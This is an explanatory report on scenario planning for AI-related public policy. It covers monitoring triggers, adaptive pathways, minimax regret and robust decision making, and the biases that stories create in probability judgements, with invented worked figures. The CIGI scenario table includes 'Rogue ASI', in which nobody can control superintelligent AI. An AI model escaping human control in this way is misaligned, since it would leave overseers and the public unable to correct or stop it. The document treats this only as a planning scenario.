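| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 10% | 50% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 50% | 100% |

No single year is more likely than 2027, but there is a 75% chance that the event happens later. Someone who saw only the title of a story set in 2027 would probably assume its writers were much more certain of that year.

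The forecasts behind the story have also moved. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues report in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that by late 2025 Kokotajlo had changed his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. They think the difference matters little in practice, because both dates are far earlier than most experts expected five years ago. That may be true for someone shaping national strategy over decades, but the difference matters to a council planning to late 2028, because only the earlier date falls inside its window.

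By November 2026, people who compared events with *AI 2027* were reaching opposite conclusions about its pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi judged that AI research was speeding up several months ahead of the story's schedule. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) Naam calculated that the original scenario overstated the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Zvi relied on METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, and Naam on how often agents finish ordinary research work, so both could be right, and there is no single answer to whether the story is on schedule.

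Without dates, part of the story might read, "If AI does much of AI research, new models arrive faster than outsiders can test them, and governments have less time to respond to each one." This version keeps the order of events and their relative speed, which planners need. It remains useful even if the first step doesn't come until 2030.

### Signs, triggers and adaptive pathways

To use an undated scenario, a planner has to notice when it starts to come true. A sign is something observable that suggests a trajectory is under way, such as redundancy notices that mention AI. A trigger is a level of that sign, fixed in advance, at which a planned action starts. For example, a retraining course might start when three local employers have announced such redundancies. A plan to "keep an eye on the job market" has no trigger, so people can argue each time that things aren't yet bad enough.

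Flood planners developed a similar approach. A dike protects the land behind it up to a certain water level, and that level stays the same whether the sea reaches it in 2050 or 2090. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), Haasnoot and colleagues built a method on this idea and illustrated it with water management in the Rhine delta. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough, and which measures could then replace it. They draw the possible sequences as a branching map, choose first steps that keep the useful branches open, and decide what to monitor so they can switch in time.

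The insurer that replaces its claims clerks with AI agents could use such a pathway to prepare for a sudden suspension of those agents. With invented figures:

| Share of claims that agents process | How the insurer would keep paying claims if agents were suspended | What it must arrange before going further |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% | The remaining clerks work overtime | An agreement with departing clerks to return at short notice |
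| 30% to 70% | Former clerks return for a few months | A reserve team that processes some claims by hand every week |
| More than 70% | The reserve team pays urgent claims and the rest wait | |

The insurer needs to make each arrangement before it moves to the next row, whether it reaches 70% in 2027 or 2030, because some steps make others impossible. For example, it can't build a reserve team from its clerks once they have left and forgotten the procedures. The sign is also easy to check, since the insurer can count its own claims.

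### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set concrete triggers for reassessing their AI plans. (Language models did most of the drafting of their report, while the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They give two examples:

- AI systems can complete software engineering projects lasting several weeks without help.
- AI systems have substantially automated more than 50% of AI research.

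If either happened, they argue, governments would have to revise the assumptions behind any scenario in which advanced AI is still far off. The first trigger may be close. If frontier models can now do tasks that take one working week, and that horizon doubles every four months, they would reach two weeks in the spring of 2027. But METR's horizon is the length of tidy tasks that a model completes only half the time, and a government would have to decide whether that counts as completing a project.

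The report also sorts policies by how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. Some are worthwhile on any timeline, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. Others make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements if advanced AI is coming soon, or waiting to see what happens to workers if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state openly which timeline they are assuming and to revisit that assumption as evidence arrives.

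They then match different policies to different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, because a model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Support for research and computing infrastructure should continue whatever the timeline, since stopping and restarting is expensive. Help for workers can respond to measured effects on jobs and wages. But the systems that provide it, such as benefits and training, can take years to set up, so a government that waited for mass redundancies before starting would leave people unprotected when they most needed help.

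Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating signs as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached a huge number of consumers very quickly, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think thresholds are hard to define in advance, people dispute what crossing one means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

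This is in slight tension with their call for concrete triggers, but the two are compatible if the cost of a response determines how automatic it is. A council can let a trigger start a cheap, reversible action, such as opening talks with a college, without further debate. For an expensive one, such as paying for 500 training places, the trigger could require councillors to meet within a month and vote, though they could still decide to do nothing.

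### How early should a trigger be?

Suppose the council thinks local employers will start dismissing clerks when AI agents can do tasks that take a person a month, or 160 hours. The retraining agreement takes a year to arrange. The council therefore has to start while the task horizon is low enough that another year of growth won't take it beyond 160 hours:

trigger = level at which harm begins ÷ growth during the lead time

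| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Trigger with a lead time of one year | Trigger with a lead time of six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 44 hours | 84 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 20 hours | 57 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | 9 hours | 39 hours |

The trigger needs to be lower when growth is faster or preparations take longer. If the level doubles every four months, each four months the council cuts from its preparations lets it set the trigger twice as high. It might save four months by reserving places on an existing course instead of designing a new one.

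In May 2026, METR added a notice to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A council using that scale could have confirmed that the horizon had passed the 9-hour trigger, but not the 20- or 44-hour triggers. Before adopting a trigger, planners should check that the measure is reliable at that level.

METR has since added much longer tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If Faisal is right that models can now handle tasks that take a working week, or about 40 hours, they have passed the 9-hour and 20-hour triggers and almost reached the 44-hour one. Two more doublings, to 160 hours, would take about 13 months on the slowest trend, 8 on the middle one and 6 on the fastest. A council that needs a year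 to prepare would be ready in time only on the slowest trend, so it should start now or find a quicker way.

The lead time is also longer than the preparation itself. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run an evaluation, and publication can come much later. In mid-August, its tracker still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The council then has to notice the result, put it on an agenda and vote. If these delays add three months to the year, the triggers fall from 44, 20 and 9 hours to about 32, 12 and 5.

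All these numbers depend on METR's tasks being a fair guide to office work. If the benchmark overstated agents' abilities in a real office by a factor of 33, as Naam's estimate for OpenAI suggests, harm would begin when the measured horizon reached about 5,300 hours. At a doubling time of four months, the trigger would rise from 20 hours to 660. The gap between benchmark and office performance would therefore affect the trigger far more than the choice among the three doubling times. The council could estimate this gap better by asking a few local employers to time agents on their own routine tasks.

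### False alarms and missed signs

A low trigger will sometimes cause a false alarm, and a high one may go off too late. Waiting for a second reading reduces false alarms, but the lead time then has to include the wait. If the second reading comes two months after the first and the horizon doubles every four months, the trigger has to be lowered from 20 hours to 14.

Using more than one sign also helps, and Sarma and colleagues recommend it. Suppose the council watches the task horizon and the number of redundancy notices that mention AI. Each sign catches 80% of real waves of job cuts but also gives a false alarm in 20% of the periods when no wave is coming. If the two signs err independently:

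| The council acts when | Real waves it catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Both signs appear | 64% | 4% |
| Either sign appears | 96% | 36% |

The retraining agreement costs £50,000 and would save £2 million in one real wave, enough to pay for 40 false alarms, so the council should act on either sign.

The calculation overstates the benefit if the signs tend to fail together. Two AI benchmarks that rely on tidy, automatically scored tasks will probably overstate AI ability in the same way, so a second benchmark adds little. Redundancy notices are better to pair with the task horizon because they come from a different source, but they arrive late, since employers issue them when the harm has already begun.

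The council could prepare cheaply at the early sign and leave the expensive action until the late one. It would negotiate the agreement with the college when the task horizon reaches the trigger, then pay for the places when redundancy notices arrive. A false alarm from the benchmark would waste only the negotiation, and the council wouldn't lose a year when the notices come.

### When AI companies hold the evidence

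The council can count redundancy notices itself, but outsiders depend on what AI companies publish to estimate RAND's second trigger, the share of AI research that AI has automated. OpenAI reports that its agents succeed without help in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them and 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models. The average would be 46% if the three kinds of task were equally common, but 55% if monitoring made up half the work and the other two a quarter each. A company's choice of weights could therefore put it on either side of 50%, although a success rate is not quite the same as the share of research automated.

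OpenAI thinks AI companies should have to track and publish such indicators. Outside evaluators can help, within limits that the companies set. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit. METR said its work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies.

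Those thresholds are part of what people in AI policy call if-then commitments, in which a developer commits to taking certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability. Anthropic has one for AI research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

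In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR then spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. Its best estimate was that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate is exactly at the threshold, and the range extends well above and below it.

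Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold then depends on how the threshold is worded. According to Rodriguez, METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. If only that part counts, AI has raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was, just short of doubling it. Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless reads the report and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company has already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily judge, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version.

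A company can also change the commitment. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One argument for such a clause is that a company's restraint may achieve little if its rivals do not hold back. But the clause makes the precautions depend on other companies' actions as well as the model's capabilities.

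A hospital that relies on AI agents should therefore not count a developer's promise as one of its safeguards. It can base its triggers on things it can check itself, such as how many appointments its staff could still book by hand in a day.

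## How do you decide when several scenarios may hold together?

With a good trigger, a planner knows when to act but still has to choose the action. The choice is harder when trajectories can overlap, because a measure that works against either of two trajectories alone may fail if both occur. Testing the options produces a grid with a row for each option and a column for each future, and the planner needs a rule for choosing a row.

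### Robust options, hedges and delayed commitment

A robust option does acceptably well in all the scenarios tested, though it may not be the best in any of them. A one-year software contract might be robust for a hospital. It costs more per month than a five-year contract, but it would be acceptable whether the software improves, stagnates or loses its supplier.

A hedge is an action that takes money or time now and reduces the loss in a particular bad case. For example, the hospital could train its staff to book appointments by hand, which would help only if the booking software failed.

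Delayed commitment means putting off the expensive part of a decision while doing the cheap preparation that keeps it possible. The hospital might agree terms with a second supplier without buying anything yet. If it waited without agreeing terms, the supplier might have no capacity left by the time it wanted to buy.

Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available choice would have in the same situation. If the hospital chooses a one-year contract that costs £300,000 more than the five-year one, and the software works well throughout, its regret is £300,000. If the supplier goes bankrupt and the one-year contract was the best choice available, the regret is zero, even though the hospital has lost money.

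### A retraining fund in four futures

Suppose a government thinks AI may replace many office workers by late 2028. It could wait and respond if that happens. It could pass a law now to tax technology companies and spend the proceeds on retraining as people need it. Or it could build up a reserve of cash and government bonds now and pay for retraining from that. The table gives invented losses in billions of pounds, including public spending and workers' lost income.

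| | Neither trajectory | Displacement alone | Correction alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| **Tax-paid fund** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| **Reserve** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The fund paid for by the technology tax costs £1 billion even if neither trajectory occurs, because the tax discourages some investment. The reserve costs £2 billion, because the government has to take the money from other services. If only displacement occurs, either fund would prevent the harm, which would cost £6 billion if the government had waited. If only a correction occurs, it adds £1 billion whatever the government has done. If both occur, the reserve still pays for courses, but the technology tax brings in very little.

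### Minimax regret

In 1951 the American statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule for tables like this one, now known as minimax regret. The planner takes these steps:

1. Find the lowest loss in each column. Here these are 0, 1, 1 and 3.
2. Subtract it from every loss in that column, which gives the regrets.
3. Note the largest regret in each row.
4. Choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

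| Regret | Neither | Displacement alone | Correction alone | Both | Worst of first three | Worst of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| **Tax-paid fund** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | **1** | 5 |
| **Reserve** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | **2** |

A government that tested its options against one trajectory at a time would choose the tax-paid fund, which never does more than £1 billion worse than the best option. If it also tested them against the combination of trajectories, it would choose the reserve, and the tax-paid fund would be almost as bad as waiting.

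### Why a plan can pass each scenario and fail in the combination

The tax-paid fund fails only when many people need retraining and the tax raises too little to pay for it. Displacement alone creates the need, but AI companies are then earning well and can pay the tax. A correction alone takes away the tax revenue when few people need retraining.

The joint effect is the loss when both trajectories occur, minus what the loss would be if their costs simply added up. For the tax-paid fund, that sum would be £2 billion: £1 billion for the tax, nothing extra for displacement and £1 billion for the correction. The fund actually loses £8 billion, so the joint effect is £6 billion. The joint effect is £2 billion for waiting, because displaced workers take longer to find jobs in a slump, and zero for the reserve.

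A planner doesn't need to test every combination of trajectories to look for those that could make a plan fail. For each plan, the planner can list the trajectories that would increase demand on it, then list those that would take away the money, staff or suppliers it relies on. If different trajectories appear on the two lists, the planner should test them together.

The same problem could arise with published scenarios. The Government Office for Science's Transformation Economy scenario has high displacement and no market fall, while Slow Burn has a market fall and little displacement. A ministry that tested a tax-paid fund against only these two might see it pass both tests and then fail in Open Frontier, which has a market fall and considerable displacement. CFG recommends stress-testing policies against a range of futures, but that range has to include the combination of conditions that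 would make the policy fail.

### How likely does the combination have to be?

Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so it would favour the reserve even if there were only one chance in a thousand of both trajectories occurring. A government that doesn't want to pay for such a remote danger can compare average losses instead. In three of the four columns, the reserve costs £1 billion more than the tax-paid fund. In the fourth, it saves £5 billion. The reserve is therefore better on average if:

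5 × P(both) > 1 − P(both)

P(both) > 1/6

A rough estimate is enough to apply this rule. A minister who puts the chance of both scenarios holding at 25% and one who puts it at 60% should prefer the same fund. They would need a more careful estimate only if their guesses fell on either side of 17%.

This threshold compares the two funds with each other. For the reserve to beat waiting as well, a second condition has to hold:

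3 × P(displacement alone) + 4 × P(both) > 1

If the chance of both is exactly one in six, the reserve is better than waiting only if the chance of displacement alone is above one in nine. If the chance of both is above one in four, the reserve is better whatever the other probabilities are.

Ministers could still go wrong by working out the chance of both from the separate probabilities. Suppose they agree that displacement has a 40% chance and a correction 30%. The average losses then depend on how often the two coincide:

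| Chance of both | Wait | Tax-paid fund | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (they never coincide) | £2.7bn | **£1.3bn** | £2.3bn |
| 12% (independent) | £2.9bn | **£2.0bn** | £2.3bn |
| 20% | £3.1bn | £2.5bn | **£2.3bn** |
| 30% (every correction brings displacement) | £3.3bn | £3.1bn | **£2.3bn** |

If the ministers assumed the trajectories were independent, they would choose the tax-paid fund. But if a slump makes employers quicker to replace staff with software, the chance of both happening could exceed one in six, which would make the reserve the better choice. The reserve has no joint effect, so its average loss is the same in every row, even if the ministers are wrong about how the trajectories are linked.

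### Robust decision making

Another weakness of minimax regret is that an option that the government rejects can still change its choice between the others. Suppose an adviser suggests gambling public money on AI companies. The gamble would gain £4 billion if neither trajectory occurred, but lose £10 billion with displacement, £5 billion with a correction and £20 billion with both. Its worst regret is £17 billion, so the government rejects it. But because the gamble would have been the best option in the first column, including it raises every other option's regret there by £4 billion. The reserve's worst regret becomes £6 billion and the tax-paid fund's stays at £5 billion, so a government following the rule would now choose the tax-paid fund, even though neither fund has changed.

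Lempert, Popper and Bankes avoided relying on a single table. In their 2003 RAND study, they set out a longer procedure called robust decision making, which works roughly like this:

1. The people involved list the options, the uncertainties and the results they care about, and analysts build a computer model that connects them.
2. The computer runs each option through a very large number of combinations of assumptions and records how well it does, often measured by regret.
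3. The analysts pick an option that does reasonably well in most of these futures and look for what its failures have in common.
4. They change the option to reduce those failures, then test it again.
5. When further changes no longer help much, they ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be before another option became the better choice.

Probabilities come in near the end, when people can see which ones matter.

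A small version of the procedure shows what the four-column table misses. In that table, each trajectory happens at full strength or not at all. Let *d* be the strength of displacement and *c* the strength of the correction, each from 0 to 1, and assume that losses change smoothly in between:

loss with the tax-paid fund = 1 + c + 6cd

loss with the reserve = 2 + c

The tax-paid fund does worse than the reserve whenever *c* × *d* is above one-sixth. When both trajectories are at half strength, the product is a quarter, and the losses are £3 billion with the tax-paid fund and £2.5 billion with the reserve. If the analysts test each trajectory at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of full strength, the tax-paid fund does worse in 13 of the 25 combinations. A government that thought the trajectories could hold together only as a crash with mass redundancies would therefore underestimate how often the tax-paid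 fund is the worse choice.

The next step is to improve the options, for example by splitting the money. If costs and benefits are proportional to a fund's size, a scheme that gets two-thirds of its money from a reserve and one-third from the tax has a worst regret of about £1.7 billion, less than either fund alone. The reserve part hedges against a correction.

The government could also delay its commitment by spending £0.5 billion now on preparing the law and the courses, and filling the reserve only when displacement begins. It might then lose £0.5 billion with neither trajectory, £2.5 billion with displacement alone and £1.5 billion with a correction alone. If both occur, the loss depends on which starts first. If displacement starts first, the government can fill the reserve before revenues fall, and it loses £3.5 billion. If the correction comes first, it has to raise the money in a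 slump, and it loses, say, £6 billion.

If displacement always comes first, this plan has a worst regret of £1.5 billion and would be the best option so far. If the correction may come first, the worst regret is £3 billion, and the government would do better to build the reserve now. Delay is a good idea only if the sign appears while the government can still afford to act on it.

### "No-regret" measures in the appliedAI study

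The appliedAI Institute applies scenarios to policy on a much larger scale. In its August 2026 update, it gives Plateau a probability of 5%, Continued Pace 50% and Accelerated Pace 45%. It advises decision-makers to prepare for the last two at the same time. It bases these probabilities on its reading of progress in new ways of building AI systems, AI agents, the automation of AI research, and robotics.

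Five per cent looks low for Plateau. The institute argues that all four areas show strong progress and that huge investment makes further gains almost certain. But Plateau also covers a halt imposed by governments, which could come even if the technology were advancing well.

The institute then lists 33 measures for Europe and labels each by how likely it is that Europe will need it. (The executive summary of the appliedAI Institute's full study counts 19 no-regret and 12 other measures, but its inventory has 20 and 13.)

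| Label | Number | Probability of need | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | 20 | 100% | AI competence centres in government; research into new AI architectures; a reskilling platform; a way to prove online that a user is human |
| Conditional | 8 | 95% | Defences against attacks by AI agents; more European computing power; agreements between unions and employers |
| Acceleration only | 5 | 45% | Plans for severe job losses; emergency tax measures; trials of new welfare systems |

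The appliedAI Institute calls a measure no-regret if Europe needs it whichever of the three courses AI takes, either because it responds to effects that have already begun or because other measures depend on it. In Savage's sense, however, a measure has zero regret only if nothing else would have been a better use of the money, and a useful measure can easily fail that test.

A budget limit makes the difference clear. Suppose a ministry has £100 million and three measures to choose from, each of which would pay for itself in every scenario.

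| Measure | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £60m | £90m | £30m |
| B | £50m | £80m | £30m |
| C | £50m | £75m | £25m |

All three measures would earn the institute's "no-regret" label. But if the ministry starts with A, it gains £30 million and can't afford either B or C, which together would have gained it £55 million. Its regret is therefore £25 million.

The appliedAI Institute scores its 20 measures on impact, urgency, feasibility and strength of evidence, but not on cost. Some are probably cheap, such as a study of which jobs are most exposed to AI. Others could cost billions, such as funding research into new kinds of AI to reduce dependence on foreign models. The measures also compete for staff. The institute reports that most public agencies know little about AI and that their legal staff are already stretched, so few governments could start all 20 at once.

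An option can have drawbacks that aren't financial. The institute lists verifiable digital identity as no-regret, though it expects some societies to resist verified areas of the internet as a threat to anonymity and free speech. A country that built such a system and then misused it might deeply regret building it.

The labels also separate measures that are almost equally likely to be needed. A no-regret measure is certain to be needed and a conditional one is 95% likely to be, because only the no-regret measure is needed under Plateau. Cost can easily matter more than this difference. A conditional measure that costs £1 million and has a 95% chance of saving £10 million is worth £8.5 million on average, while a no-regret measure that costs £5 million and is certain to save £10 million is worth only £5 million.

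The institute also has an interest in the list, because it proposes to lead five of the measures, including the study of exposed jobs, the reskilling platform and help for small firms. All five are labelled no-regret. The institute is a non-profit and open about its role, but a finance ministry would want someone else to check the calculations.

The list is still useful as a first sort, because a measure that helps under only one course of AI needs a stronger case than one that helps under all three. But it can't show how the measures would perform if trajectories combined. The institute warns that fast displacement would cut income and payroll taxes, which provide 50–70% of government revenue, just as more people needed support. One of its no-regret measures is therefore to work out how to tax the value that AI agents create. This is close to the tax-paid fund in the example above and would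 face the same danger. The institute varies only the speed of AI progress, so it has no separate market correction to test the idea against.

### A Canadian exercise on national security

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a one-day scenario workshop. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, organised it with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the method and the scenarios.

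They combined five possible speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control over AI and three numbers of leading developers (many, a few or one). This gave 30 combinations, from which they chose five. They deliberately favoured extreme cases, which they thought governments had neglected.

| Scenario for 2030 | What has happened | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI is only slightly better than in 2026 but widely used | Promote adoption; strengthen cyber defences |
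| Precarious Precipice | AI does many computer tasks better than people, and might suddenly improve further | Manage disruption; coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more groups control superintelligent AI | Cooperate to reduce the risk of war |
| Hyperpower | One group controls superintelligent AI | Cooperate to make sure it serves everyone |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody can control superintelligent AI | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

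A planner can find robust measures by checking whether the responses to one scenario would also help in the others. Defences against cyber and biological attacks appear under both AI Stall and Precarious Precipice. Isolated computers and paper backups appear under Rogue ASI, in case governments have to shut down the internet, but they would also help a hospital during an ordinary cyber attack.

Other responses conflict, because a response to one scenario can make another more likely. For Hypercompetition, Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments bring AI companies under democratic control before the companies build superintelligence. But they also list nationalisation and forced mergers among the things that could leave fewer developers at the frontier. A government that followed this advice might therefore avoid a contest between companies but end up closer to Hyperpower, where the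 main danger is that a small faction takes control. The retraining table avoids this problem by assuming that the choice of fund doesn't affect which trajectory occurs, though a heavy enough technology tax could help cause a correction.

AI Stall contains an actual example of the tax-paid fund. More people need retraining and income support, and governments pay for it from the extra revenue that AI generates, which works because the economy is growing. But many companies also catch up with the stalled frontier and prices fall, so investors who had expected large profits might well pull out. Cass-Beggs and da Mota mention economic crises among the factors that they mostly left out and invite readers to vary. A government that added such a crisis to the scenario would find that its retraining budget could shrink just as more people needed retraining.

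They argue that even a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for a government to have no plan. The case for any particular measure depends as much on how well it would work as on the 5%. A 5% chance of losing £1 trillion justifies spending up to £50 billion on a measure certain to prevent the loss, but only up to £5 billion on one with a one in ten chance of preventing it.

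### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a post from October 2025, explains the story-writing test that the group later used for *Plan A*. At each step, the writers ask what happens next, and whether anyone could do better for themselves by acting differently. The post lists six kinds of weakness that this can reveal:

- slogans with no content, such as a call for democratic, multinational AI development that doesn't explain how it would work
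- bad analogies with earlier technologies
- goals nobody has thought through, such as beating China to human-level AI without knowing what to do with the lead
- people or countries that ignore their own incentives, such as treaty members who never look for a way out
- inconsistencies between parts of the plan
- plans that miss the main problem, such as relying on liability law when two developers are racing to build AI that they may not control

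The team found an inconsistency in its own story. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, but neither could check the other's compliance without technology that mostly didn't exist yet. So the team added a crash programme to an earlier part of the story to develop that technology.

The post's example of a bad analogy is retraining. Workers displaced by earlier machines moved into new kinds of jobs, but if AI could do all knowledge work, it might soon do the new jobs too. That would undermine all three options in the retraining table, which assumes that retrained clerks can find work. The reserve would still be the most useful, because the government could spend it on income support instead of courses.

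The reserve could be spent before it is needed. If the correction comes first, the finance minister will be short of money and have a strong incentive to spend the billions in a fund that few people yet need. The money will then be gone if displacement follows. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance of this when both trajectories occur, and that the loss is then £9 billion, the same as with waiting. The reserve's average loss in the fourth column rises from £3 billion to £5 billion, and it does better than the tax-paid fund only if the chance of both trajectories is above one in four. A law protecting the reserve would bring that threshold back towards one in six.

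AI Futures Project accepts that a story in which a plan works doesn't prove the plan is good. It compares the story to the blueprint in a construction bid, which a client should demand but which doesn't win the contract alone. The biggest risk, in its view, is that writers become too attached to one story, because people tend to think an event is more likely once they have imagined it in detail. It therefore wants policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds.

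For a small policy that can't solve the whole problem, the post suggests imagining a future in which the policy makes a difference, then asking how likely that future is and how much the writer had to change the expected course of events to get there. This is a good test for the retraining reserve, which matters most if two things happen together.

One reader objected that the question about incentives assumes rational leaders, and that a public insult might change American AI policy without changing the country's interests. The post allows for people who act against their interests, as long as the writer explains why. But a government could write a logical scenario and still be surprised when a minister acts out of anger.

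### Are robust choices timid or costly?

A critic could say that this way of deciding leads governments to buy protection they never use. The reserve costs £2 billion if neither trajectory occurs. Ten similar reserves for ten unrelated dangers would cost £20 billion over two years in which none of the dangers occurred, and the money might have paid for research or hospitals. On this view, a planner who always minimises the worst regret will settle for mediocre results and never make a large bet that could succeed.

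Regret includes missed gains as well as losses, so the charge of timidity doesn't fit the method very well. In the retraining table, waiting looks like the most cautious option but has the largest worst regret. Moving slowly is also risky in Precarious Precipice, where a country that adopts AI too slowly falls behind its rivals, while one that adopts it too widely becomes vulnerable to failures in systems it depends on.

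The objection about cost is fairer, but a government can calculate the cost. If the chance of both trajectories happening is 5%, the reserve costs £0.7 billion more on average than the tax-paid fund. A government could reasonably refuse to pay that, or look for a cheaper hedge, such as an agreement with colleges that lets it buy places later at a fixed price. It can also choose hedges that help against several dangers. One reserve shared across the ten dangers would cost much less than ten separate reserves, provided that the dangers were unlikely to occur together.

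Extreme scenarios are harder to deal with. If a planner adds Rogue ASI to the retraining table and gives it a loss thousands of times larger than the others, whichever option reduces that loss even slightly will have the smallest worst regret. The planner would then be choosing a retraining fund for its tiny effect on human survival. To avoid this, planners have to decide which scenarios to include in each decision, which requires some view of how likely each scenario is, even if they never write down a number.

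Robustness also matters less when mistakes are easy to reverse. A council that rents a chatbot by the month can choose the best one available today and cancel if something changes. Robustness matters more when a government decides how much to keep in reserve, because it can't go back and save the money once a slump has begun.

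## Does planning with scenarios improve judgement and decisions?

The choice between the tax-paid fund and the reserve depended on whether ministers put the chance of displacement and a correction together above one in six. A minister who has just read a detailed account of a crash with mass redundancies may well give a higher figure than one who hasn't. Psychologists have good evidence that stories about the future change what people believe. It is much less certain that the new beliefs are more accurate, and few studies have looked at whether people who use scenarios make better decisions.

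### A story can seem likelier than one of its parts

A combination of events can't be more likely than any one of them. In the earlier example, three independent trajectories had only a 6% chance of all occurring. Yet a story in which fast gains cause an accident, governments respond with restrictions and investors get scared could feel more convincing than the statement that AI investment will fall.

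Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They tested for it in 245 Canadian students and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the congress attendees were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some participants estimated the probability of an outcome in 1983, and others estimated that of the same outcome together with a possible cause.

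| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption drops by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and American consumption drops by 30%: 0.36% |

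The forecasters rated the invasion and the diplomatic break together as more than three times as likely as the break alone.

The forecasters may have reasoned sensibly, because none of them saw both versions. Those who read only about the diplomatic break may not have thought of Poland, and the others may have raised their estimates because they learned of a way the break could happen. If so, the story improved their judgement. But this wouldn't explain the errors people made when they compared two such statements directly. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, but 58% of the students chose it.

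Tversky and Kahneman think the error arises because people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely the two are to happen together. The higher figure then raises their estimate for the combination. A reader who remembers the 80% from the call-centre example but not the 16% makes a similar mistake.

The error was less common when the two parts were less closely linked. The rate fell to 29% when the students had to combine one man's heart attack with the age of an unrelated man. Errors were also much rarer when the two parts seemed to contradict each other. Planners will therefore probably overestimate the likelihood of combinations with an obvious causal story, such as fast gains followed by an accident and restrictions. They may give too little attention to fast gains during an investment crash, because the two don't seem to go together.

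Stories can also make a plan seem more likely to succeed than it is. Suppose a retraining scheme has ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success. Every step looks safe, but the chance that all ten succeed is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). The other 40% is spread over many different failures, none of which makes an especially good story. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warned against relying on them to estimate probabilities.

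Simple changes to the question reduced this error. In another version of the health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. The error rate fell to 31% when students first had to estimate the percentage of men over 55, and it was 25% when the question asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. A planning group could estimate each trajectory separately before estimating any combination, and ask in how many of 100 possible futures each would occur. This might work less well for futures than for men in a survey, since nobody can count futures.

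### More detail, higher probability

An outcome can also seem likelier when someone lists the ways it could happen. According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In its simplest form, the theory says:

judged probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for the alternative)

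Support means how strong the evidence seems to the person judging. Suppose someone asks a councillor whether AI will seriously disrupt local employment by late 2028. She thinks mainly of redundancies at the insurer. Her support is 2 for disruption and 3 for no disruption, so her answer is 2 out of a total of 5, or 40%. A colleague then reminds her that a market crash could stop local firms from hiring and that a suspension of AI agents could close the call centre. Her support for disruption rises to 3 and her answer to 50%. If the colleague had instead described several ways the town could carry on much as before, raising her support for no disruption from 3 to 5, she would have answered 29%.

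Her new answer may be better than her old one if she had forgotten the crash. But the answer depends on which side is described in more detail. A typical scenario set contains several pages on each dramatic trajectory and perhaps a line on "none of the above". Planners can reduce this imbalance by writing an equally detailed account of two years in which none of their trajectories happens.

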